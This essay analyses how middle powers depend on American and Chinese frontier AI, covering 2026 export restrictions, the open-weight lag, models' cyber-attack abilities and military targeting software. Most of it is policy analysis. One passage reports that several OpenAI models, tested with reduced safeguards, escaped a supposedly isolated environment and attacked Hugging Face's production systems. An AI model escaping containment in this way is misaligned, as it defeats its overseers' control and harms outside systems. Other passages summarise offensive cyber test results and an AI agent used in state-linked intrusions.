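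Europe's political reaction was much larger than these losses would suggest. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, says the French response united politicians who agree on little else. Jordan Bardella, on the right, urged support for Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman said the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and stressed that measures should not discriminate against partners.

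European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, while both models were still unavailable. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive. If so, some of America's closest allies met the president without openly asking him to restore their access. They may have expected the dispute to end soon, or preferred to raise it in private.

RUSI also mentions that, around this time, the Commission announced a package of technological sovereignty measures, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The June restrictions probably strengthened support for both, but governments and companies rarely prepare such plans in a few weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski have since proposed, among other things, that countries pool their capabilities regionally.

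Customers may have reacted too. CEPA's *Mythos Danger* argues that European and Asian buyers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models are an obvious choice. This fits the idea that coercion drives customers away, but showing that would require sales or usage figures, because a company can say it is worried about American suppliers and still renew its contract.

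### Was it aimed at allies?

Christakis criticised the directive, but he argues that it was not a "kill switch" against Europe. On his reading, the government wanted to withdraw the models from everyone, and the directive singled out foreigners only because export controls cannot restrict Americans. Officials reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, and turned to export controls when that failed because they were the fastest legal tool available. The alternatives fitted badly because emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to taking a product off the market.

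This explains the letter of 12 June well, but the partial exemption of 26 June less well. When the government began letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again, it approved American ones first. Because the exemption covered their foreign employees, a French engineer at an approved American power company could have used the model, while a French power company could not. The government may have started with the organisations it knew best, but for several days the restriction still favoured American ones, and allied cyber defenders had to wait.

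Allies also benefited because Americans had lost access too. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence, legal authority and conditions for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). None concerned allies. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

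This pressure would be weaker if only foreigners lost access. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not check users' nationality, and any developer that wants to avoid another global shutdown now has a reason to build such a check. The next similar order might therefore affect only foreigners and last longer.

Some observers suspect that the real target was Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If the quarrel with Anthropic was the reason, allies lost access to two models because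 of a domestic dispute they could neither foresee nor influence.

In that case, a contract with a second American developer would have protected buyers well, since GPT-5.5 remained available throughout. But two weeks later the government was also influencing who could use OpenAI's newest model. A second American supplier helps when the US government is in a dispute with one developer, but does little against a policy that covers both.

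During the restrictions, the US government made demands of Anthropic. In under three weeks, before the controls ended, the company trained the new filter and promised the government earlier access to its models, computing power and staff to help with testing. The government asked nothing of France, Britain or Japan, whereas in March 2025 it had made clear to Ukraine what it wanted before it would resume sharing intelligence. The June 2026 restrictions give middle powers good reason to plan for losing a model overnight, but they do not show that Washington uses AI access to coerce its allies. Showing that would require a case in which it offered to restore a model in return for a trade concession or a vote, or gave one ally access and refused another for political reasons.

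## How much does it matter to be behind the frontier?

If a foreign government cuts a country off from the best models, the country can still run open-weight models on its own hardware. Its loss then depends on how much worse those models are, as it did for the users who lost Fable 5 in June 2026. In late 2026 open-weight models were about three to four months behind on the best-known measures, and considerably further behind on some others. Many civilian uses can probably tolerate a lag of that size, but the same lag does more harm if progress speeds up. A country that relies on open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to publish them.

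### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first reached an open-weight model's score. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

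An open-weight model falls a day further behind the frontier every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and another 29 days passed before Raschka's count. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. These lags at release show no clear trend.

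Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on this index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and seven points. The extra month is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the scores of individual models are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 158.2, with an overlapping range of 155 to 166. The gap also changes with each release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five points on 1 September.

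Mozilla also compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. On this measure, open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models double their task length about every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks roughly 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by months. Raschka gives Llama 3.1 405B a lag of 71 days, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, which implies that Llama matched GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, used different tests and found that Llama had only caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. No open model matched GPT-4o on those tests until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

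Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private, so developers cannot see their questions in advance. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The analysis dates from some time after January 2025 and may be out of date, but the difference between the public and private results is a reason to distrust the smallest estimates. The lag also varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

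### The Carnegie Endowment's four worlds

A lag measured in months does not show how much usefulness a country gives up. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, uses the term "frontier premium" for how much more useful the best models are than open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Its paper *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that a middle power's strategy should depend on the size of this premium and the speed of frontier progress. Progress can be fast or slow and the premium large or small, which gives four possible worlds.

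In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few build systems that others cannot easily copy. Laboratories find ways to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and American chip controls help widen the gap with China. Washington then has the means and a motive to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think a middle power's best hope may be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

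The names of the other three worlds suggest where they belong, and the likely losers in the table follow from the conditions in each.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Countries likely to lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Those that supply nothing the United States needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Those that Washington trusts least |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Those whose firms and ministries are slow to change |
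| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Slow adopters, though they have time to catch up |

The Netherlands would have some protection in Chokepoint World because leading chipmakers need lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. A country that mainly sells services would have much less protection. If the premium were small, the Dutch advantage would matter less, and a country with well-run hospitals and tax offices might do better than one with a chip industry.

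Late 2026 looks closest to Transform or Die, because progress is fast and anyone with enough hardware can run a model about three months old. The June restrictions showed what Chokepoint World might look like. Winter-Levy and his colleagues warn that the world may move between the four scenarios, and that the two variables are connected, since training with ever more computing power could both speed up progress and increase the leader's advantage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by contrast, assumes that the period in which American leadership can shape the spread of AI is short and probably getting shorter, which fits a small premium better than a large one.

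A national frontier model would help a middle power most in Chokepoint World, but the secrecy and computing costs that create that world would also make the frontier hardest to reach. If the premium is small, a national model is easier to build but less useful.

### The case that a lag is tolerable

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. These are technologies that many industries can use, such as electricity or computing. Ding disagrees with the usual view that a country rises by dominating the most advanced new industries and collecting the profits. He thinks it gives too much credit to a few famous industries and too little to the ordinary engineers who put a technology to work in the rest of the economy.

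Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. Britain's early lead is often attributed to cotton and steam engines, but he emphasises iron machinery, which British firms in many trades could use because the country had so many skilled mechanics. France had first-rate scientists but fewer such mechanics. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economy. Its factories had widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and its colleges were training large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses, helped by a larger supply of people trained in software, spread computers through the economy more effectively.

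If AI follows this pattern, Germany or South Korea could gain more from training engineers to use models than from training a model. But the pattern rests on only three cases, all of great powers over several decades. The technologies in those cases were also hard to take back. Once American factories had learned to make interchangeable parts, no foreign government could stop them. A country that rents access to an AI model has less security, because the supplier can switch it off overnight. Ding's theory therefore makes a stronger case for not building frontier models where firms can keep what they adopt, as they can with open-weight models.

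In a Foundation for American Innovation paper, Anton Leicht and Dean Ball urge middle powers to compete in adopting frontier AI. They do not claim that older models are good enough, and their first open question is which contracts, technical arrangements and institutions could guarantee access to imported models. They also expect AI to move income from workers to owners of capital, and from the countries that use models to those that build them. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should keep buying frontier models but not build them. He thinks there is a decent chance they will need the very best AI for at least some purposes, and that a responsible middle power should not give up access to it.

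In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo are less worried about using older models. They argue that AI developers will struggle to keep the value they create, because customers may be able to change supplier just by editing a configuration file. Developers therefore have to compete on price, and open-weight models limit what they can charge. MiniMax M2.5, which they describe as the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, about 22 times as much.

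People who think being behind the frontier matters little expect most of the value to go to chip companies, which have few competitors, and to the organisations that use AI well. They think the lack of a better model rarely holds those organisations back. A tax authority could use AI to look for fraud, but even with a model six months newer, it would still have to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal. From 2009, the United States spent $27 billion digitising hospital records, yet more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in.

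The price comparison overstates the savings from using a model slightly behind the frontier, because it sets a cheap model against an expensive one of higher quality. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on another Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the 22-fold price difference suggests. Price per token can also understate the cost of a weaker model if it needs more attempts to finish a job.

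Customers seem willing to pay for the best models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth suggests that many businesses see a real difference between the newest model and one a few months older. It does not refute Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who accept that the companies may sell enormous amounts while earning thin margins, and Todd also thinks competition keeps prices below the value customers receive. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over repetitive tasks in particular, which would leave harder and more valuable work to closed ones.

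Low prices also do not guarantee access, since the competing American companies are all subject to the US government. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that much of AI's economic benefit could go to other countries because most of the resources AI must be combined with are outside the United States, but only if those countries can secure access. Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge the danger and want middle powers to pay jointly for an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier, both as insurance against a cut-off and to keep the market competitive. One of their readers objected that if models are becoming a cheap commodity, Europe should let American companies compete to supply them and build businesses that use their products. The objection is commercially persuasive, but it does not address the risk of a cut-off.

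### The case that a lag compounds

All of this assumes that being ahead does not itself make the leader faster. In AI it might, because developers use their best models to build the next ones. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

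METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year.

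Epoch AI's scores also suggest faster progress. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a rise of about one point a month. Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), a rise of more than two points a month since April. The trend is rough because it is based on three models, and choosing different dates would change it.

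Suppose the best model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a country always uses models that are six months old. Each doubling of task length is worth €50 million a month to its economy. The numbers are invented. The monthly cost of the lag is then:

monthly loss = (lag ÷ time the frontier takes to double) × value of one doubling

| Frontier doubles every | Longest task, best model | Longest task, six-month-old model | Doublings missed | Monthly loss |
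|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 hours | 8 hours | 1 | €50 million |
| 3 months | 16 hours | 4 hours | 2 | €100 million |
| 2 months | 16 hours | 2 hours | 3 | €150 million |

The country is six months behind in every row, but its loss triples as the frontier speeds up. To keep the loss at €50 million when the frontier doubles every three months, the country would have to halve its lag. The calculation assumes that a doubling is worth the same no matter how soon the next one follows. If offices and hospitals can only reorganise at their usual speed, each doubling might be worth half as much when doublings come twice as often, and the loss would stay at €50 million. Garicano and Saa-Requejo would expect something like this in most of the economy. An extra doubling may keep its full value in scientific research, or in a contest with an opponent who has the newer model.

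Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra works at METR but gives this as her own opinion. If that happened, being even three months behind could matter more than any economic estimate suggests. But the extrapolation extends one contested trend a long way, and a government would be unwise to base its whole policy on it.

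Followers can also use AI in their research, so they won't necessarily fall further behind when one company accelerates. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its speed-up look larger than it was. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. So far there is good evidence that the frontier is moving faster, but little evidence that the lag in months is growing much.

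Followers might still lose ground if the leaders hide more of their work. At Anthropic's request, METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, because the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A follower that cannot read about a method has to rediscover it. It may also lose the chance to learn from the models themselves, since distillation requires access to a stronger model's answers. If Washington restricted the best closed models, open-weight developers that learn from them might slow down too, so a country could lose its first choice while its fallback improved more slowly. Interconnects points to another advantage that is hard to copy, since closed laboratories may be able to train their models directly on feedback from users.

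Developers may also keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. His figure of 93 days therefore measures the lag behind models the public can buy. If a laboratory used a model internally for three months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro's real lag behind the frontier would be about twice as long. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, Leicht discussed where this could lead for countries without leverage. The episode summary describes it as "a gradual but irreversible decline".

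### Are open weights a secure fallback?

Nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded, which makes them much safer than a rented model. But the country has no guarantee of getting newer weights, and the ones it has will become outdated. If no better open-weight model appeared for a year after December 2026, a ministry running Kimi K3.1 Pro would go from about three months behind the frontier to about fifteen. The value of open-weight models as a fallback therefore depends on companies, the best of which are Chinese, continuing to give away models that are expensive to develop.

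On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. They would also cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) used in defence, core government work or important information infrastructure. A general-purpose model trained for commercial customers would probably fall outside these bans.

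The draft also covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it leaves out access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's server. The draft could therefore restrict the form of access that would give a middle power real independence, which is having the weights on its own hardware. Renting a model on a Chinese server would remain easy, but China could cut off that service at any time.

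China's draft export controls treat open-weight models more favourably than others. AsiaOne reports that technology already public through open-source releases is exempt, and that new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at the Berlin firm Sinolytics, says in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that in most cases an export control does not mean a ban. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but firms have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports.

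Even simplified licensing would let Beijing delay or stop the next release. It would work poorly as a way to put pressure on one country, because anyone can copy weights once they are public. China could not give Kimi's successor to Brazil and reliably keep it from France. The greater danger for France is that Beijing stops publication for reasons unrelated to France, such as no longer wanting American companies to benefit.

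Companies may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba's Qwen models have been among the most popular open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists two of the more capable versions, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API. A developer that falls behind gains attention by giving its model away, but it has more reason to keep the weights private once it has a model that customers would pay for.

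The United States could make Chinese models harder to use even if China kept publishing them. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and that June members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. Mozilla's September 2026 edition reports that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it". An American ban would not directly bind a hospital in Madrid, but it could affect a Spanish bank with a branch in New York, much as American sanctions drove European companies out of Iran against their governments' wishes. A ban might also make the models harder to download, because Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open weights, is an American company, so a government that wants to be able to fall back on Chinese models should keep its own copies.

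A country that lost access to new Chinese models, or did not trust them, could turn to Amazon's Ergo. By Raschka's figures, this would put it six months behind the frontier instead of three, and it would again depend on an American company. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that has published the weights, data and training code of a national model, but that model is not among the leading ones Raschka compares.

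A country also cannot reproduce a model from its weights alone. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. Engineers can adapt such a model to local needs, but they would struggle to train its successor from what the developer published. The country also needs to have the hardware in place before a cut-off. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone would nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. Serving a whole civil service would take many such sets of chips, and a country that waited for an emergency to buy them would need an American company to sell them.

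## What does a military or a cyber defender lose by relying on foreign models?

A slightly outdated model slows an office down a little, but a cyber defender using one may face an attacker with a newer model. Tests show that the best closed models can do things to a computer network that the best open-weight models could not do in mid-2026, so losing access to the closed models could leave a defender exposed. Armed forces have less to lose from a weaker model, because they depend at least as much on the software that connects a model to their data. Much of that software is also American, but building a national frontier model would not replace it.

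### How capable are models of attacking a network?

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published findings in March 2026 on how well the best public models could carry out a realistic simulated attack on a company. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress. The best model of early 2026 got through more than half of the attack, completing nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and their activity tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

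Models improved quickly after that. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, against closed American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on two tasks. The first was to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's engine into working attacks. The second was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which requires 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the network attack.

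| Model | Flaws turned into the most severe kind of attack (of 41) | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks (of 10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 0 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American closed models | 20 on average | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a member of the public would get less help from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through it that was built in on purpose, so it was much easier to attack than a well-run bank's network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a larger benchmark with 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks, found that frontier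 systems could complete a fair share of such tasks but were not yet reliable from start to finish. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap in the table may have narrowed.

The gap looks smaller when measured in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But the closed models in that comparison date from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI has seen. The institute does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. Kimi K3 scored zero on the hardest part of the July test, and a defender who needed that ability could not have gained it by running the model for longer.

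### What happens to a defender without the best models?

A model that can help an attacker exploit a flaw can also help a defender find and fix it. Suppose a closed model can find a flaw today and open-weight models will be able to find it in six months. A defender with the closed model has six months to fix the flaw before anyone with a downloaded model can exploit it, while a defender without it starts looking at the same time as those attackers. If an attacker already has the closed model, the defender without it starts six months behind.

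Attackers have used closed models. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and the attackers had to check the agent's results because it sometimes invented them. They compare a country whose defenders lack frontier tools to an underfunded organisation with old systems that faces better-equipped attackers and cannot use AI to keep up.

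Few defenders had access to the strongest models when they first appeared. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026) says that Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 main partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. AISI also got access, and by June Anthropic had offered access to the European Union. OpenAI gave the European Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most other governments and central banks had access to neither model.

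The excluded countries still gain something when others use these models. If an American company finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used browser, a hospital in Lisbon gets the fix with its next update. The company has much less reason to examine a tax system that only Portugal uses. A country needs its own defenders and its own access to a good model to protect such software.

In a British pilot, teams from nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search the government's published code for weaknesses. UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. Some of the weaknesses were previously unknown, and the organisations fixed all the critical ones. With well-designed tools around them, many frontier and near-frontier models were about equally good at scanning code. A country with only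 open-weight models could therefore probably do much of this work, as long as it had people who could tell real flaws from false alarms and fix them.

The usual reply to fears about attackers with frontier models is that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as missing updates and default passwords. The group that used Anthropic's agent also relied on familiar weaknesses. In April 2026 the British government recommended the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) likewise calls effective security controls the best line of defence. A ministry that has not updated its servers would gain more from updating them than from a national frontier model.

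This reply is right about where most governments should spend their next million euros, but it becomes weaker as attacks become cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can afford many failures at those prices. Models may also find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, which would leave even diligent organisations with known, unrepaired weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that basic failings cause most intrusions today, but they treat the lack of frontier access as a danger that grows as models improve.

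In July 2026 an accident at OpenAI forced a defender with weaker models to fend off stronger ones. During an evaluation, several of OpenAI's most capable models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped an environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help repel the attack, which took considerable effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Hugging Face employs unusually skilled engineers, and a regional water company might have done worse with the same tools.

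### What did frontier models do in the Iran war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Palantir, an American data company, became its main industrial partner after Google withdrew. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision software marks possible targets, and staff can compare weapons, order a strike and watch its effects in the same system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have struck before.

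Anthropic's Claude was the large language model inside Maven. Palantir's documents and former officials suggest that such a model answers analysts' questions in ordinary language, summarises documents, looks for patterns in thousands of detections and helps develop possible courses of action. There is little public evidence of how much Claude added. An anonymous American intelligence official estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

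Claude probably contributed little to the best-documented gain. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir and Anthropic did not announce their partnership to bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so most of the saving in staff seems to have come from computer vision and putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

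Fast strikes did not bring the United States victory over Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

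Some of the strikes were disastrous mistakes. On the first day, one hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170 deaths. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

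Faster targeting might be worth far more to a middle power than it was to the United States in Iran. The United States was attacking a weaker country and could choose when to strike, whereas Lithuania or Poland would need to find and hit advancing Russian units within hours.

### Who relies on American military software?

NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven in 2025 without considering rival bids. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the purchase took six months, among the fastest in the alliance's history, and that nine member countries were already using the system. Ukraine has also used it widely. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland signed a contract for Maven on or shortly before 30 November 2026.

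Other members want to replace Palantir's software or avoid adopting it. Denmark has a seven-year deal for Maven and another Palantir product but now wants a local replacement, according to Euronews (2026). The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years. Germany's shortlist for a military data platform does not include Palantir. A person familiar with that list told Reuters that none of the options would match Palantir, but they should provide about 80% of what Germany needs within a year (The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*).

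Helsing, Germany's best-known domestic supplier of military AI, does not make frontier models. In June 2026 Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract for the company to build software that shares data across combat aircraft (Stan, 2026, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*). In November Helsing delivered the source code of its first release to the German procurement office. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes the software as state-owned. Having the code should make it easier for Germany to change the software itself or hire another company to do so.

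France depends more on a domestic language model. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets all its forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models, software and services (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). Luxembourg's defence ministry also has a contract with Mistral. France is working with several suppliers to develop Arcadia, which would do the same job as Maven, and its procurement agency expects a version ready for field use by mid-2027.

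Buying from a European neighbour also creates dependence. Officials in Berlin fear that Arcadia, a French rival to Palantir, would create a new dependency, according to The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. India's experience with France suggests that the fear is reasonable. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts that France sold India Rafale fighter jets but withheld the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons.

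### How could a force lose its AI in wartime?

The supplier's government could stop the service, as the June 2026 restrictions and the pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine showed. It could also ask a company to stop, as the White House did during the Iran war, when the American satellite firm Planet Labs announced that it would withhold images of the conflict zone indefinitely. Gupta worries that the supplier could slow a model down or quietly substitute an older one, which would be harder to notice. A customer could detect this by giving the model the same test every day and comparing the results, but it would still need an alternative if the scores fell.

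Software that runs on a ministry's own classified network is harder to switch off from abroad than a website, but it still needs licences, repairs and updates, and sometimes the supplier's engineers. If the supplier cut these off, the harm would probably be gradual, as data formats changed and faults accumulated, and the ministry would have time to finish a replacement if it had already begun one.

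The supplier might also limit what the customer may do. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite network there. AI companies set limits in their terms of service. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two renegotiated the contract in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

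The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required its contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic sued under two laws. A federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the other. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The United States thus treated a supplier's control over a model as dangerous even though the supplier was American and subject to American law. A middle power that buys from the same companies has at least as much reason to worry about that control, and it has far less power over the companies.

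The dispute also shows how hard it can be to replace a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for those networks.

A ministry that uses a national model may still face limits set by its supplier. Mistral is a private company and could refuse a use that the French army wanted, just as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. France would be better placed to resolve such a dispute because its own courts and parliament could settle it. A ministry running an open-weight model on its own machines would not need the developer's permission for each use, though it should check the licence before building anything important on the model.

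Enemies can also attack the buildings where models run. In 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in what Gupta calls the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Iran then named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Palantir, as legitimate targets. A country outside the war could have lost access to hospital software that it ran in one of those data centres.

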